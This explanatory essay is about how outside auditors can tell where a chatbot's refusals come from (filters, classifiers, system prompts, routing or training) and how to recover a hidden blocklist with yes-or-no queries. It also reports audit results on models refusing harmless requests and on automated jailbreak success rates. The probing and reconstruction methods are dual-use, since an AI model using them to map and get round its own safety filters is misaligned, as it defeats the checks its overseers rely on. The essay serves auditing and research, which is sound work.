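# Identifying the source of a language model's refusals from black-box queries

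## Where a chatbot's refusal can come from

A refusal is a chatbot reply, error or cut-off that withholds what the user asked for. Chatbots refuse requests for weapon designs or gossip about private people, and they sometimes refuse harmless requests. Most refusals look alike on the screen, but they can have different sources, because a product such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a language model and other software around it, and several of these parts can stop a message.

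A chatbot's refusal can come from a blocklist, an explicit list of strings or combinations of strings that trigger a refusal, or from a separate classifier, a model trained to label inputs or outputs as allowed or not. Both are external filters because they sit outside the chatbot's own model. A learned refusal is one that the chatbot's model generates itself because of its training. Two other sources are often overlooked. One is a written instruction that the company running the chatbot places before the conversation, and the other is routing, the automatic choice of which model gets the message.

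"Why did it refuse?" combines three questions: which component refused, what form its decision takes (such as a fixed rule or a generalization from examples), and how it came to decide that way. Engineers at the company that runs the chatbot can at least look up which component refused. Researchers, journalists and regulators usually have only black-box access, so they can send inputs and see outputs but can't see logs, code or the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

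### How a language model writes, and how it learns to refuse

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Two runs on the same message can differ at an early word, so that one answers and the other begins "I can't". The model generates a learned refusal the same way as any other sentence, so the wording can vary and a second try may not produce a refusal at all.

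Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The model acquires a settled habit of refusing only in later training, when developers show it requests paired with the replies they want, or score its replies and adjust its weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. This later training also changes how the model responds to requests that were not in the training data. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also trains its models to consider context, so they may refuse an ordinary-looking message because of what the user wrote earlier.

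This training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In the biology tests of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the new model scored 0.998 for handling severe requests safely, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for not refusing benign requests needlessly fell from 0.989 to 0.978. OpenAI trains these refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two safeguards don't make the same mistakes. If one misses a harmful request, the other may still stop it, but either can also block a harmless request.

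### The path of one message

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that people can use in an app or through an API, the interface that other programs connect to. The chatbot answers questions about thousands of people, but when a user asks about a fictional person, "Who is Mara Quill?", it replies "I can't help with that." The chatbot also refuses to write a poem about Mara Quill or translate a sentence that contains the name. None of its replies explains why.

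The question enters through the **interface**, which can refuse before any component examines the words, for example because the user has used up a quota or the account is locked. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a brief from McGill University, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI as products and found that Meta AI frequently stopped a conversation at a harmless opening message and then locked the account for 24 hours. Someone who asked about Mara Quill during such a lock would get a refusal unrelated to the question.

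Next comes the **input filter**, if the product has one. A blocklist compares the text with its entries, while a classifier typically computes a score and blocks above some threshold. Either may cover more than the user typed. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the classifiers on two of the company's models check memory, files, web search results and content from connected services along with the request. Such a filter could block a question about quarterly sales because Mara Quill's name appears in the attached spreadsheet. When an input filter blocks a request, the user sees a notice, and a program that calls the API gets a response without content. In the format described in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, that response is labeled as a refusal and may name the policy area. Anthropic also warns there that benign work can trigger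 the classifiers.

**Routing** can come before or after this check. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a product that combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them by the type and complexity of the conversation. Smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced tests of a safety router that moves single messages on sensitive and emotional topics to another model (statement reproduced in Willison 2025). ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, and The Decoder reported that the switch became obvious only then. Anthropic's apps rerun many flagged requests on a less capable model and show a notice. API customers have to turn this feature on, and the API may then send later messages in the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. The refusal about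 Mara Quill could therefore come from a model the user never picked, when the one they selected in the menu would have answered.

A refusal can come from the **system prompt**, a text that the software puts before the user's message and in which the operator sets out the chatbot's role, tone and limits. One line, such as "Do not discuss Mara Quill", may be enough. The model has been trained to follow such lines and words the refusal itself, so the result can read exactly like a refusal learned in training, even though an employee could remove its cause in a minute. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives rapid updating as one benefit of supplying a policy this way, in that case a policy on when the model must ask before taking a risky action on a computer. Outsiders can sometimes read the system prompt. For example, Anthropic's reference page *Claude Fable 5* lists the one that the company's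 apps use for that model.

When the model generates its reply, it can produce a refusal it learned in training, even if no instruction or filter is involved. For example, the question may resemble the requests for private information that it learned to decline.

An **output filter** checks the reply during or after generation. OpenAI scans certain conversations in real time. For two of the GPT-5.6 models, it also added activation classifiers, which use the model's internal numerical state and can stop an answer partway. The user may see a biography of Mara Quill begin and then stop.

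Last, the **interface** again determines what reaches the screen. It may remove a partial answer, show an error or add a crisis line number. An added warning doesn't mean the chatbot refused. Steel and colleagues found a crisis resource in 49 of 84 test conversations about self-harm, and in three of those 49 the chatbot still produced the harmful content.

A real case resembles the invented one. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) at Harvard published a screenshot in which ChatGPT answers "Who is Jonathan Zittrain?", a question about the center's director, with "I'm unable to produce a response." Other names, including David Mayer, Jonathan Turley and Brian Hood, had the same effect. 404 Media reported that the chat ended if one of these names appeared anywhere in a prompt, or if a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. In an Ars Technica report that the AI Incident Database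 reproduces, Benj Edwards traced the behavior to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The reversed name fits that explanation, since "David Mayer" would first have appeared in the reply.

### The refusal boundary and what an outsider can observe

The refusal boundary separates the inputs a system answers from the inputs it refuses. Because models sample their replies, a system may answer an input on one try and refuse it on another. The boundary can therefore be defined using p(x), the probability that the system refuses input x. An input counts as refused when p(x) is above one half or another stated threshold.

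Several components contribute to that probability. Write a(x) for the probability that an input filter blocks x, m(x) for the probability that the model refuses x once it receives it, and b(x) for the probability that an output filter blocks the reply when the model has answered. Leaving locks and quotas aside,

p(x) = 1 − (1 − a(x)) (1 − m(x)) (1 − b(x)).

A system prompt changes m, and routing replaces one model's m with another's. An observer who repeats a query many times can estimate p, but not a, m and b separately. If every question about Mara Quill fails, then p = 1, and any one of a = 1, m = 1 or b = 1 would explain it. An input filter that always blocks also hides everything behind it. If the company deleted the name from its blocklist, it might find that the model refuses as well. Steel and colleagues had this problem with Meta AI, which blocked 87% of test conversations outright.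 Meta offered no public API at the time, so they could not observe the underlying model separately.

The boundary can differ between users and change over time. For accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, GPT-6 Astra applies a stricter boundary, also trained into the model, that excludes most of the dual-use security work it normally allows. Two auditors with different account histories could therefore get different results. During the McGill audit, Google replaced one Gemini model with its successor. In small samples, attempts to elicit self-harm content succeeded in 10 of 12 runs before the change and 4 of 12 after it, while attempts to elicit bullying messages aimed at a child rose from 1 success in 6 runs to 6 in 6.

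A single try can mislead even when the product and date are fixed. Steel and colleagues ran each test up to three times, and the attack succeeded on some tries but failed on others in 27% of the 140 combinations of product, access route, language and target. The chatbots' own randomness explains only part of this variation, because the attacking model wrote new prompts each time.

With black-box access, an outsider can repeat a query, change one word, or switch language, account or access route, and record the wording, timing and any label of each reply. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains, for instance, that the testing software Inspect records which model served each reply when Anthropic's API passes a declined request to another model. The outsider can't see filter scores, unpublished system prompts or, in many apps, which model is answering. Steel and colleagues treat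 an API as the vendor's product with the fewest layers around the model, though one that may still have its own filters. They reached it through a broker, OpenRouter, which adds another layer between the user and the model.

### Why the source matters

One reason to identify the source of a refusal is to establish who is responsible for over-blocking. A person whose name a chatbot will not print may want to know whom to complain to. If a business has built its chatbot on another company's model, the business is responsible for refusals caused by its system prompt, while the model's developer is responsible for those the model learned. In the ChatGPT case, the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that the API was unaffected, which suggests that the block was in the consumer app rather than the model.

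Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* disputed Edwards's claim to know why the names were on the list. Edwards replied in the comments that the filter dated from April 2023 and a defamation settlement with Hood, an Australian mayor. This explains Hood's entry better than Mayer's. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* reported that OpenAI would not tell reporters whether the block was related to David Mayer, a late theater professor whose name a Chechen rebel had used as an alias. Outsiders could identify the filter with some confidence and still not know how a given name had got on its list.

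Which part of a chatbot causes a refusal also matters legally. In a policy memo on the same audit, Steel and colleagues point out that Canada can regulate the app and the API system but not the model, which companies train abroad.

The source also determines which repair would work:

| Source of the refusal | In the Mara Quill example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The name is an entry on the list | Delete the entry |
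| Separate classifier | Questions about Quill score as harassment | Change the threshold or retrain the classifier |
| Learned refusal | Training on privacy requests carries over to Quill | Train the model further and release the new version |
| System prompt | A line forbids the topic | Edit the line |
| Routing | Messages with the name go to a stricter model | Change the routing, or retrain the stricter model |

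Further training of the model would not affect a blocklist entry, but a developer can delete one entry quickly and leave the others in place. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer" within days, while other names still produced errors.

A result about a chatbot product can be mistaken for a result about the underlying model, or the reverse. OpenAI runs the main safety evaluations in its system cards without system-level safeguards, so those figures describe the model's learned refusals, not the refusals a ChatGPT user would see. Steel and colleagues tested products instead. Their automated attacker obtained the harmful content in 62% of runs against ChatGPT's API and 38% against its app. They don't attribute the gap to the app's filters or any other cause, because the models also differed. The API runs used GPT-5.3-chat,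 while the app served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the larger GPT-5.5 the rest of the time.

The brief is less careful with Meta AI, whose blocks it attributes to a "classifier". As it acknowledges, Meta does not disclose what screens messages in the app. A hard block could equally come from a blocklist, or from a classifier and a blocklist together. The audit also did not score benign requests that a product wrongly blocked. Attacks on Meta AI succeeded in only 5% of runs, but a filter that stops conversations at a harmless first message would also produce a low success rate, even if it could not recognize a harmful message.

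## What "hard-coded" and "learned" mean for an outside observer

Benj Edwards traced ChatGPT's refusal of certain names to a hard-coded filter. "Hard-coded" here covers three claims: the block sits outside the language model, it responds to an exact string, and a person put the string there. "Learned" usually implies the opposite on all three. In practice, a refusal often fits "hard-coded" on some of these points and "learned" on others, so it helps to ask about each separately.

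Component refers to whether the refusal comes from the model's weights or from something outside them. Form refers to whether the decision depends on an explicit condition, which an input either meets or doesn't, or on graded similarity to past cases. Origin refers to whether a person wrote the condition, developers trained the behavior on purpose, or it arose as a by-product of the training data.

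People often call external filters hard-coded, but a filter can be a separate classifier, which is also learned. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* attributes one kind of API refusal to classifiers that check a reply while the model is still generating it. Whether such a classifier or the model's own policy (its trained way of responding) caused a refusal is a question about which component was responsible, not about whether the refusal was hard-coded or learned.

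### Cases that mix the categories

A regular expression is a written pattern that software compares with a text. Suppose a filter uses the pattern "mara quill" and ignores capitals. It blocks every message containing that string, including messages nobody has written yet, so handling new inputs isn't a sign of learning. It also blocks a question about an unrelated Tamara Quillen, which a user might mistake for a model's confusion even though the filter applies an exact condition. An engineer may type the pattern, or a program may derive it from thousands of flagged messages.

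Suppose engineers run a blocklist over a million messages and train a classifier to predict its decisions. A person wrote the list, but the classifier decides by a score. It may agree with the list on nearly all ordinary messages and differ on rare ones, such as those that misspell the name or ask about a Mara Quinn. An auditor who never sends those rare messages could describe the boundary accurately and still misidentify the mechanism.

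A refusal triggered by one exact string can also have more than one explanation. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a long test string that triggered a refusal, so that they could check how their software handled one. A page by Nick Frichette now lists this behavior as deprecated. The obvious way to build such a feature is to check for an exact match outside the model. A developer could also train the model to refuse the string, which would put the refusal in the weights. In ordinary use the two would look the same, because almost no other text resembles 64 random-looking characters. If someone changed one character, the string would no longer match exactly, but the trained model might still refuse it.

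A rule in a system prompt is explicit text outside the weights, but the model has to interpret it, so even a rule that one person wrote in a minute can have an unclear boundary. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) used short stories about rule-breaking to test how language models interpret rules. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noisy interruptions. A silent dog would violate the text of that rule but not its purpose, and a screeching parrot would do the reverse. Similarly, the line "Do not discuss Mara Quill" doesn't specify whether translating a sentence that contains her name counts as discussing her, or whether answering a question that describes her without naming her does.

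Companies also publish rules that reach the model only through training. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that the company mostly wants its model to apply broad principles, but uses "hard constraints" for some high-stakes behaviors the model should never engage in. It lists predictability and ease of testing as advantages of such bright lines. The constitution itself, *Claude's constitution*, warns that training is difficult and that the model's behavior might not always match the text. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that the constitution gives little context on how Anthropic incorporates it into training. A reader can learn from the constitution what Anthropic intended, but not whether the trained model contains anything like an explicit condition.

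| Case | Component | Form | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expression | Outside the model | Explicit condition | Usually written by a person |
| Classifier that imitates a blocklist | Outside the model | Score with a threshold | Trained on a written list's decisions |
| Model trained to refuse one test string | Weights | Nearly exact in ordinary use | Trained on purpose |
| System-prompt rule | Text outside the weights, applied by the model | Explicit text, open to interpretation | Written by a person |
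| Published hard constraint | Weights, unless filters also enforce it | Stated as a rule, unknown after training | Written, then trained |

### Block's lookup table

The classifier that imitates a blocklist raises a general problem, which is that different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block took this to its limit. Block's target was the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. The argument runs as follows:

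1. A person can type only finitely many different sequences of sentences in an hour, because the number of typable letter strings is finite.
2. Some of these sequences are conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. A large and clever team could in principle list them all.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the user answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.
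4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything a user types within the hour.
5. Yet the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance.

Block concluded that two systems could behave alike in every possible conversation even though only one is intelligent. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects this and attributes the unintelligent system's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behavior, not its inner processes. The argument about refusals doesn't depend on who is right, because it needs no premise about intelligence. A table that lists every message up to some length, each with a probability of refusal, could have the same refusal boundary as a model that learned to refuse.

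A finite record of behavior is even easier to reproduce. A table with 5,000 rows can match the results of an auditor's 5,000 queries. The table could contain any response to messages the auditor didn't send, so the record alone doesn't determine the answer to the next query.

The obvious objection is that the machine would be too large to build. Block estimated that there are 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposed, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his aim was to refute a definition of intelligence.

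That reply doesn't help explain a real product, because an auditor's claim is empirical and no company has stored 10^1500 conversations. Block reasoned the same way about people, arguing that common sense and the experimental evidence count overwhelmingly against the idea that humans are string-searching machines.

Successful predictions also favor some explanations over others. Suppose an auditor guesses that a chatbot refuses exactly those messages that contain "Mara Quill", then writes 20 new messages, half of them with the name, and predicts every result correctly. If the chatbot were instead following a table filled in by coin flips, all 20 predictions would be right with probability 2^−20, or about one in a million, so the auditor has good evidence that the name affects whether the chatbot refuses.

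The test doesn't distinguish a blocklist from a learned refusal, because both could produce this pattern without a giant table. Block also described a smaller hybrid that might do as well as most people. It combined a modest store of conversations with keyword tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist. A chatbot with a short blocklist in front of it is also a hybrid, and is easy to build. Size rules out a complete table but not a small one, and the formal limits on identifying a machine from its behavior apply even to compact machines.

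### Whether experiments can tell rules from similarity

Psychologists face the same difficulty with people. Someone who sorts animals correctly may be applying a rule or comparing each animal with remembered ones. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, asked whether any experiment can separate the two, and began with an argument that none could because each process can mimic the other. Take any rule R that assigns an output to each input, and define the dissimilarity of two inputs as

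D(x, y) = 0 if R(x) = R(y), and 1 otherwise.

Sorting by similarity under D gives exactly the same answers as the rule. Conversely, a rule can be to compute similarities and choose the nearest case.

Hahn and Chater escape this by looking at how a system matches a new item to what it has stored. The match may have to be strict, so that a condition is either met or not, or it may be partial, so that it comes in degrees. The stored item may be more abstract than the new one or equally specific. Applied to refusals, this gives four possibilities:

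| | Stored item is more abstract than the message | Stored item is as specific as the message |
|---|---|---|
| Strict match | Rule: any message containing "Mara Quill" | Memory bank: a list of complete banned messages |
| Partial match | Prototype: a profile of typical harassing messages | Similarity: the most similar past message was refused |

D then no longer counts as a measure of similarity, because it isn't graded and it treats different inputs as at least as alike as identical ones.

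This preserves the distinction but doesn't make it observable from outside. Hahn and Chater discuss a rule that puts an animal in a category if it has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. A simple neural network or a comparison with a prototype can give the same answers through different internal processes.

They also separate following a rule from behavior that a rule merely describes. Newton's laws only describe the planets' orbits, whereas a motorist stops at a red light partly because of a rule in the motorist's head. On this account, the standard neural networks of the time neither followed rules nor computed similarity, because they stored no rules or past cases to compare with an input. Activity simply flowed through their weights. Rules that researchers extract from such a network only describe its behavior.

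If that verdict carries over to today's language models, a learned refusal may be neither rule-based nor similarity-based. It may not carry over fully, because transformers, the networks behind most chatbots, compare parts of their input with one another. A system prompt complicates this further by giving the model an actual rule, so a refusal that depends on that rule is closer to the motorist's case than to the planets'.

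Hahn and Chater also point out that although a strict match leads to an all-or-none decision, such a decision doesn't imply a strict match. An auditor could easily assume that it does. A classifier can compute a finely graded score and still block only what scores above 0.8. A sharp, repeatable refusal could therefore come from a blocklist, a classifier or a well-trained model. In *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, Hahn (2005) later criticized a proposal that defined a rule by the typical consequences of using one. Calling every abrupt refusal "hard-coded" likewise treats a typical consequence of hard-coding as its definition.

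Several of the experimental tests that Hahn and Chater reviewed can count against one explanation without establishing the alternative. For example, experimenters can present items that satisfy a rule but look more like members of another category. If people classify these items by appearance, they aren't using that particular rule, but they may be using another rule or something that is neither rule nor similarity. In another test, people who have learned to press a button longer for larger shapes can extend the pattern to shapes larger than any they have seen. This is strong evidence that they aren't just copying their response to the nearest past case, but a simple network can extend the pattern without any rule.

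Hahn and Chater conclude that no single test decides between the two broad classes, although several tests that agree may be persuasive. Fully specified theories, such as "this app blocks any message containing these ten letters", are easier to compare than vague ones such as "this app uses rules", which make almost no definite predictions. Processes that give the same answers can also differ in secondary ways, such as how easily someone can modify them. That is why OpenAI's quick unblocking of only "David Mayer" pointed to a list.

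### Training systems on cases where the predictions differ

Researchers can choose everything a machine learns from, which they can't do with a person. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) used this control to build a test in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. In their illustration, a learner sees green diamonds labeled "dax", and purple diamonds and purple circles labeled "fep". It must then label a green circle. Color alone explains every example, so a rule-based learner answers "dax". An exemplar-based learner, which relies on overall similarity to past examples, is undecided because the green circle shares its color with a dax and its shape with a fep.

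As a baseline, the researchers train the learner without the purple circles. Both kinds of learner should then answer "dax". Their measure is the difference in accuracy on the test items:

accuracy without the extra examples − accuracy with them.

The measure is zero for rule-based generalization and increases with reliance on exemplars. It gave the expected results on systems of known type. It was zero for a linear model that can use only simple boundaries and high for a method that works by similarity, with neural networks in between.

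Dasgupta and colleagues then trained a small network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When none of the training reviews contained the word "film", the network correctly classified 84% of the test reviews that did. When the training data also included "film" reviews that all had the same sentiment, accuracy on "film" reviews with the opposite sentiment fell to 30.1%, because the network had learned to associate an irrelevant word with the label.

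Refusals could arise in the same way. If a word appears in training mainly in requests that developers want refused, a model may learn to refuse harmless requests that contain it. To an outside observer, this would look like a blocklist entry, even though nobody wrote one or intended the effect.

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, found that the answer depends on where the information is. They trained small transformers on artificial data with the same design. The transformers generalized entirely by rule from examples that had shaped their weights, and by similarity from examples that appeared only in the input. But a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text, generalized partly by rule from examples in its input, while one with 1 billion hardly did.

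Later studies haven't settled on one form either. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) reports that transformers doing arithmetic relied on similar problems from their training. Further training GPT-3.5-turbo to quote and follow the rule at each step extended its range from sums of up to five digits to sums of up to twelve. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o1-mini judged which numbers belonged with the examples it was shown. It chose numbers close to a single example but picked out a rule when given three. Tenenbaum had already argued in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999) that one process of statistical inference can look rule-based in some situations and similarity-based in others.

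To tell whether a model follows rules or generalizes from stored examples, an outside observer needs test cases where the two explanations predict different behavior. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) examines how the language model GPT-J turns invented adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". It compares GPT-J's choices with the predictions of a rule-based model and an exemplar-based model, both fitted to GPT-J's training data. Regular endings did not distinguish the two, since both models matched GPT-J on 89.3% of adjectives in "-able" and 99.7% of those in "-ish". For "-ous", where English varies, the best exemplar model matched 70.3% and the best rule model 65.7%. For "-ive" the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The case for exemplars therefore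 rests partly on other evidence, including GPT-J's sensitivity to how often individual words occurred in its training data.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed a small GPT-2 model through training and found that it distinguished whole classes of verbs no later than it distinguished verbs within a class. In one comparison, the class difference appeared 50 training steps earlier. This differs from what Hofmann and colleagues found but doesn't contradict it, because they studied a different part of grammar in a different model, after training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes networks that first generalized, then moved toward memorization with more training on the same data. Knowing that a model learned a behavior therefore tells an observer little about whether it learned a general rule or memorized examples.

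An auditor of a commercial chatbot can't repeat most of these experiments, because they require control over the training data or access to it. The auditor can put examples into a prompt, as Chan and colleagues did, but this tests how the model uses those examples, not how it acquired a refusal. The auditor can also write down specific candidate explanations and send inputs for which they predict different responses. For the invented chatbot, these inputs could include a question about Tamara Quillen and a description of Mara Quill without her name. If the chatbot refuses the first and answers the second, it is probably matching text. If it does the reverse, it is probably responding to who the question is about.

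## Recovering a blocklist exactly with yes-or-no queries

A blocklist explains refusals in a form that an auditor can write down completely and check entry by entry. If a chatbot refuses messages because of such a list, an outsider can in principle reconstruct it by sending messages and recording whether the chatbot refuses each one. Theorists worked out in the 1980s how many queries this takes, and researchers studying internet censorship in China have since recovered tens of thousands of filter rules in a similar way. However, these methods assume that a list exists and can return plausible keywords from a system that doesn't have one.

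### A blocklist as a logical formula

Suppose the chatbot in the Mara Quill example has a blocklist with two entries. One blocks every message that contains both "Mara" and "Quill", and the other blocks every message that contains both "Quill" and "address". As a formula, the list is

refuse = (Mara AND Quill) OR (Quill AND address),

where each word stands for the statement that the message contains it. Logicians call an OR of ANDs like this one disjunctive normal form, or DNF. Each bracket is a term and corresponds to one entry on the list. The formula is also monotone, because it doesn't contain NOT. Extra words can complete another term but can't undo a complete one, so adding text to a refused message never makes it allowed. For a filter that matches strings instead of whole words, and so also catches "Tamara Quillen", the same formula works with strings in place of words.

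Dana Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) compares several kinds of questions that a learner could ask about an unknown rule. In a membership query, the learner asks a yes-or-no question about a single input, such as whether the chatbot refuses "Who is Mara Quill?" In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether a complete description of the rule is right and gets either a yes or a counterexample, which is an input that the description gets wrong.

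Angluin proved that a learner with both kinds of query can recover any monotone DNF formula exactly. For a list of m entries over n possible words, at most mn membership queries and m + 1 equivalence queries are enough. A list of 100 entries over a vocabulary of 10,000 words would therefore take at most a million membership queries, although 2^10,000 different sets of words could appear in a message. The procedure is short:

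1. Start with an empty list, which predicts that the chatbot refuses nothing.
2. Ask whether the current list is right. If the answer is yes, stop.
3. If not, take the counterexample, a message that the chatbot refuses although the list predicts an answer.
4. Delete one word and send the rest. If the chatbot still refuses, leave the word out for good. If it answers, put the word back. Do this once for each word.
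5. Add the remaining words to the list as a new entry and return to step 2.

The words left after step 4 are a minimal trigger, meaning that the chatbot refuses them but would answer if the auditor removed any more. Suppose the first counterexample is "Write a poem about Mara Quill".

| Word deleted | Message sent | Chatbot | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | a poem about Mara Quill | Refuses | Leave it out |
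| a | poem about Mara Quill | Refuses | Leave it out |
| poem | about Mara Quill | Refuses | Leave it out |
| about | Mara Quill | Refuses | Leave it out |
| Mara | Quill | Answers | Put it back |
| Quill | Mara | Answers | Put it back |

After six membership queries, the auditor has the entry Mara + Quill. A second equivalence query might return "Find the address of novelist Quill", which six more membership queries reduce to address + Quill. The third equivalence query returns yes, for a total of 12 membership queries and three equivalence queries. This total doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary, because the procedure only tries deleting words in the counterexamples.

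One pass through the words is enough because the rule is monotone. If the chatbot answers a long text after "Mara" is removed, it will also answer any shorter part of that text without "Mara", so the auditor never has to test the word again. Each counterexample also yields a new entry. Because the list so far contains only genuine triggers, the only possible counterexample is a message that the chatbot refuses but that contains no trigger on the list. The trigger found in that message must therefore be new.

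The queries can recover every entry except redundant ones. If the company also listed Mara + Quill + poem, no query could reveal that entry, because Mara + Quill already blocks every message it covers.

### What an auditor loses without equivalence queries

No commercial service answers equivalence queries, in which an auditor submits a reconstructed list and gets back either a yes or a counterexample, a message that proves the list wrong. Angluin's substitute is random sampling. The auditor draws messages at random from some source, sends them, and compares the results with the list's predictions. The first mismatch serves as the counterexample, and a long enough run without one counts as a yes.

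The mathematics shows how long the run has to be. A list that is wrong about a share ε of the messages survives q random checks with probability at most (1 − ε)^q. To keep the total risk of accepting such a list below δ, the auditor can use

q = (1/ε) (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

messages in place of the i-th equivalence query. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first check takes 369 messages, and each later check takes about 69 more than the one before.

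The resulting guarantee can be nearly useless for a blocklist. If the chatbot refuses fewer than 1% of ordinary messages, an empty list predicts its behavior correctly more than 99% of the time and meets the standard. Perhaps one message in a million mentions Mara Quill, so a random sample of a few hundred would almost certainly not include her name. The auditor has to sample from a source with many likely triggers, and the result depends on which source they choose.

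An auditor might hope to manage without counterexamples by choosing membership queries more cleverly. Angluin showed that no method can do this efficiently for every list. Take n pairs of words, and suppose the auditor already knows that the chatbot refuses any message that contains both words of a pair. The list has one further entry, T, which consists of one word from each pair:

refuse = (x₁ AND y₁) OR (x₂ AND y₂) OR … OR (xₙ AND yₙ) OR T.

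If the pairs are Mara and Quill, home and address, and phone and number, the unknown entry might be Mara + address + phone, or any of seven other combinations. The auditor can send three sorts of message:

- If a message contains both words of some pair, the chatbot refuses it whatever T is.
- If a message contains no complete pair and omits both words of at least one pair, the chatbot answers it whatever T is, because T needs a word from every pair.
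- If a message contains exactly one word from each pair, the chatbot refuses it only if those words are T.

Only a message of the last sort provides information, and each one eliminates just one of the 2^n candidates, so an unlucky auditor needs 2^n − 1 queries. With 30 pairs that is more than a billion, or 34 years at one query per second. Angluin's proof holds even if the auditor may also use equivalence queries, which propose a whole list, and is told only whether the list is right. A single counterexample would solve the problem, because if the auditor proposed a list with only the known pairs, the only message that could refute it would be T.

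The known entries cause the difficulty. Without them, the auditor could put all the words into one message and then delete words from it. Censorship researchers face a milder version of this problem when a long test text contains a rule they have already found. Knockel and Ruan (2021), in *Measuring QQMail’s automated email censorship in China*, built their test emails character by character and skipped any character that would have completed a known rule. This doesn't help in Angluin's example, because a message that avoids the known pairs can test only one candidate.

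Blocklist entries of 30 words are unrealistic, and short entries are much easier to search for. A vocabulary of 10,000 words contains 49,995,000 pairs, but a message of 100 different words tests 4,950 of them at once, so covering every pair takes at least 10,100 messages. That is a lot for one person to type into a chat window, but a program could send them if the service accepts long strings of unrelated words.

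Equivalence queries alone would not be enough either. Angluin and Slonim point out in *Learning Monotone DNF with an Incomplete Membership Oracle* that this task takes exponential time with only equivalence queries. Their method also handles missing answers, which for an auditor could mean timeouts or rate limits. Even if half the membership queries return nothing useful, it recovers the formula exactly using on the order of mn² queries in expectation. Later work by Angluin and co-authors also allowed for false answers, but all of these methods still need someone to supply counterexamples.

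### Isolating a keyword in a long text

Researchers start from texts that are likely to contain something forbidden, such as news articles, and look for the part that triggers the refusal. Deleting one character at a time from a text of 1,024 characters would take 1,024 queries. Bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possibilities, takes far fewer.

Suppose a text of 1,024 characters contains a single banned keyword. The auditor sends the first 512 characters. If the system refuses, the keyword ends in that half, and the auditor tries the first 256. If it answers, the keyword ends later, and the auditor tries the first 768. Each query halves the number of places where the keyword could end, so ten queries find its last character, since 1,024 is 2^10. Up to ten more queries, which remove text from the front instead, find its first character, for about 20 in all. A text twice as long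 would need only two more.

An entry that combines several keywords takes more work to recover. The procedure finds one keyword and tests whether it triggers the block alone. If it doesn't, the procedure keeps it and searches the earlier text for another, repeating this until the keywords found so far are enough to trigger it together. The details are easy to get wrong, partly because keywords can overlap. For example, "Xi Jinpingif" contains "Xi", "Jinping" and "gif".

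The Chinese messaging app WeChat blocks a message only if the message contains every keyword in a listed combination. Xiong and Knockel (2019), in *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering*, analyzed the method researchers had been using to isolate these combinations and designed a replacement that needed on average 10.3% as many messages. According to a summary of the paper by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, the new method took 35.47 messages per news article, compared with 342.72 for the old one.

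The older method also gave wrong results in 44% of the test cases, mainly because it missed keywords that occurred more than once in an article. Repetition can cause this error when a procedure tests each mention by deleting only that mention from the full article. If the article mentions "Quill" twice, deleting either mention leaves the other in place, so the system still refuses and neither mention appears to matter. Angluin's procedure avoids this by keeping the first "Quill" deleted while it tests the second.

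Sending fewer messages mattered because WeChat accounts were hard to obtain. According to Lantern's summary, platforms had begun to require non-virtual phone numbers for registration, and they banned test accounts after a certain number of sensitive messages. The researchers tested 5,521 articles and confirmed 1,956 combinations between September 2017 and October 2018. The cost of accounts was the main limit on the study's size. An auditor of a chatbot may face the same constraint if the company suspends accounts that provoke many refusals.

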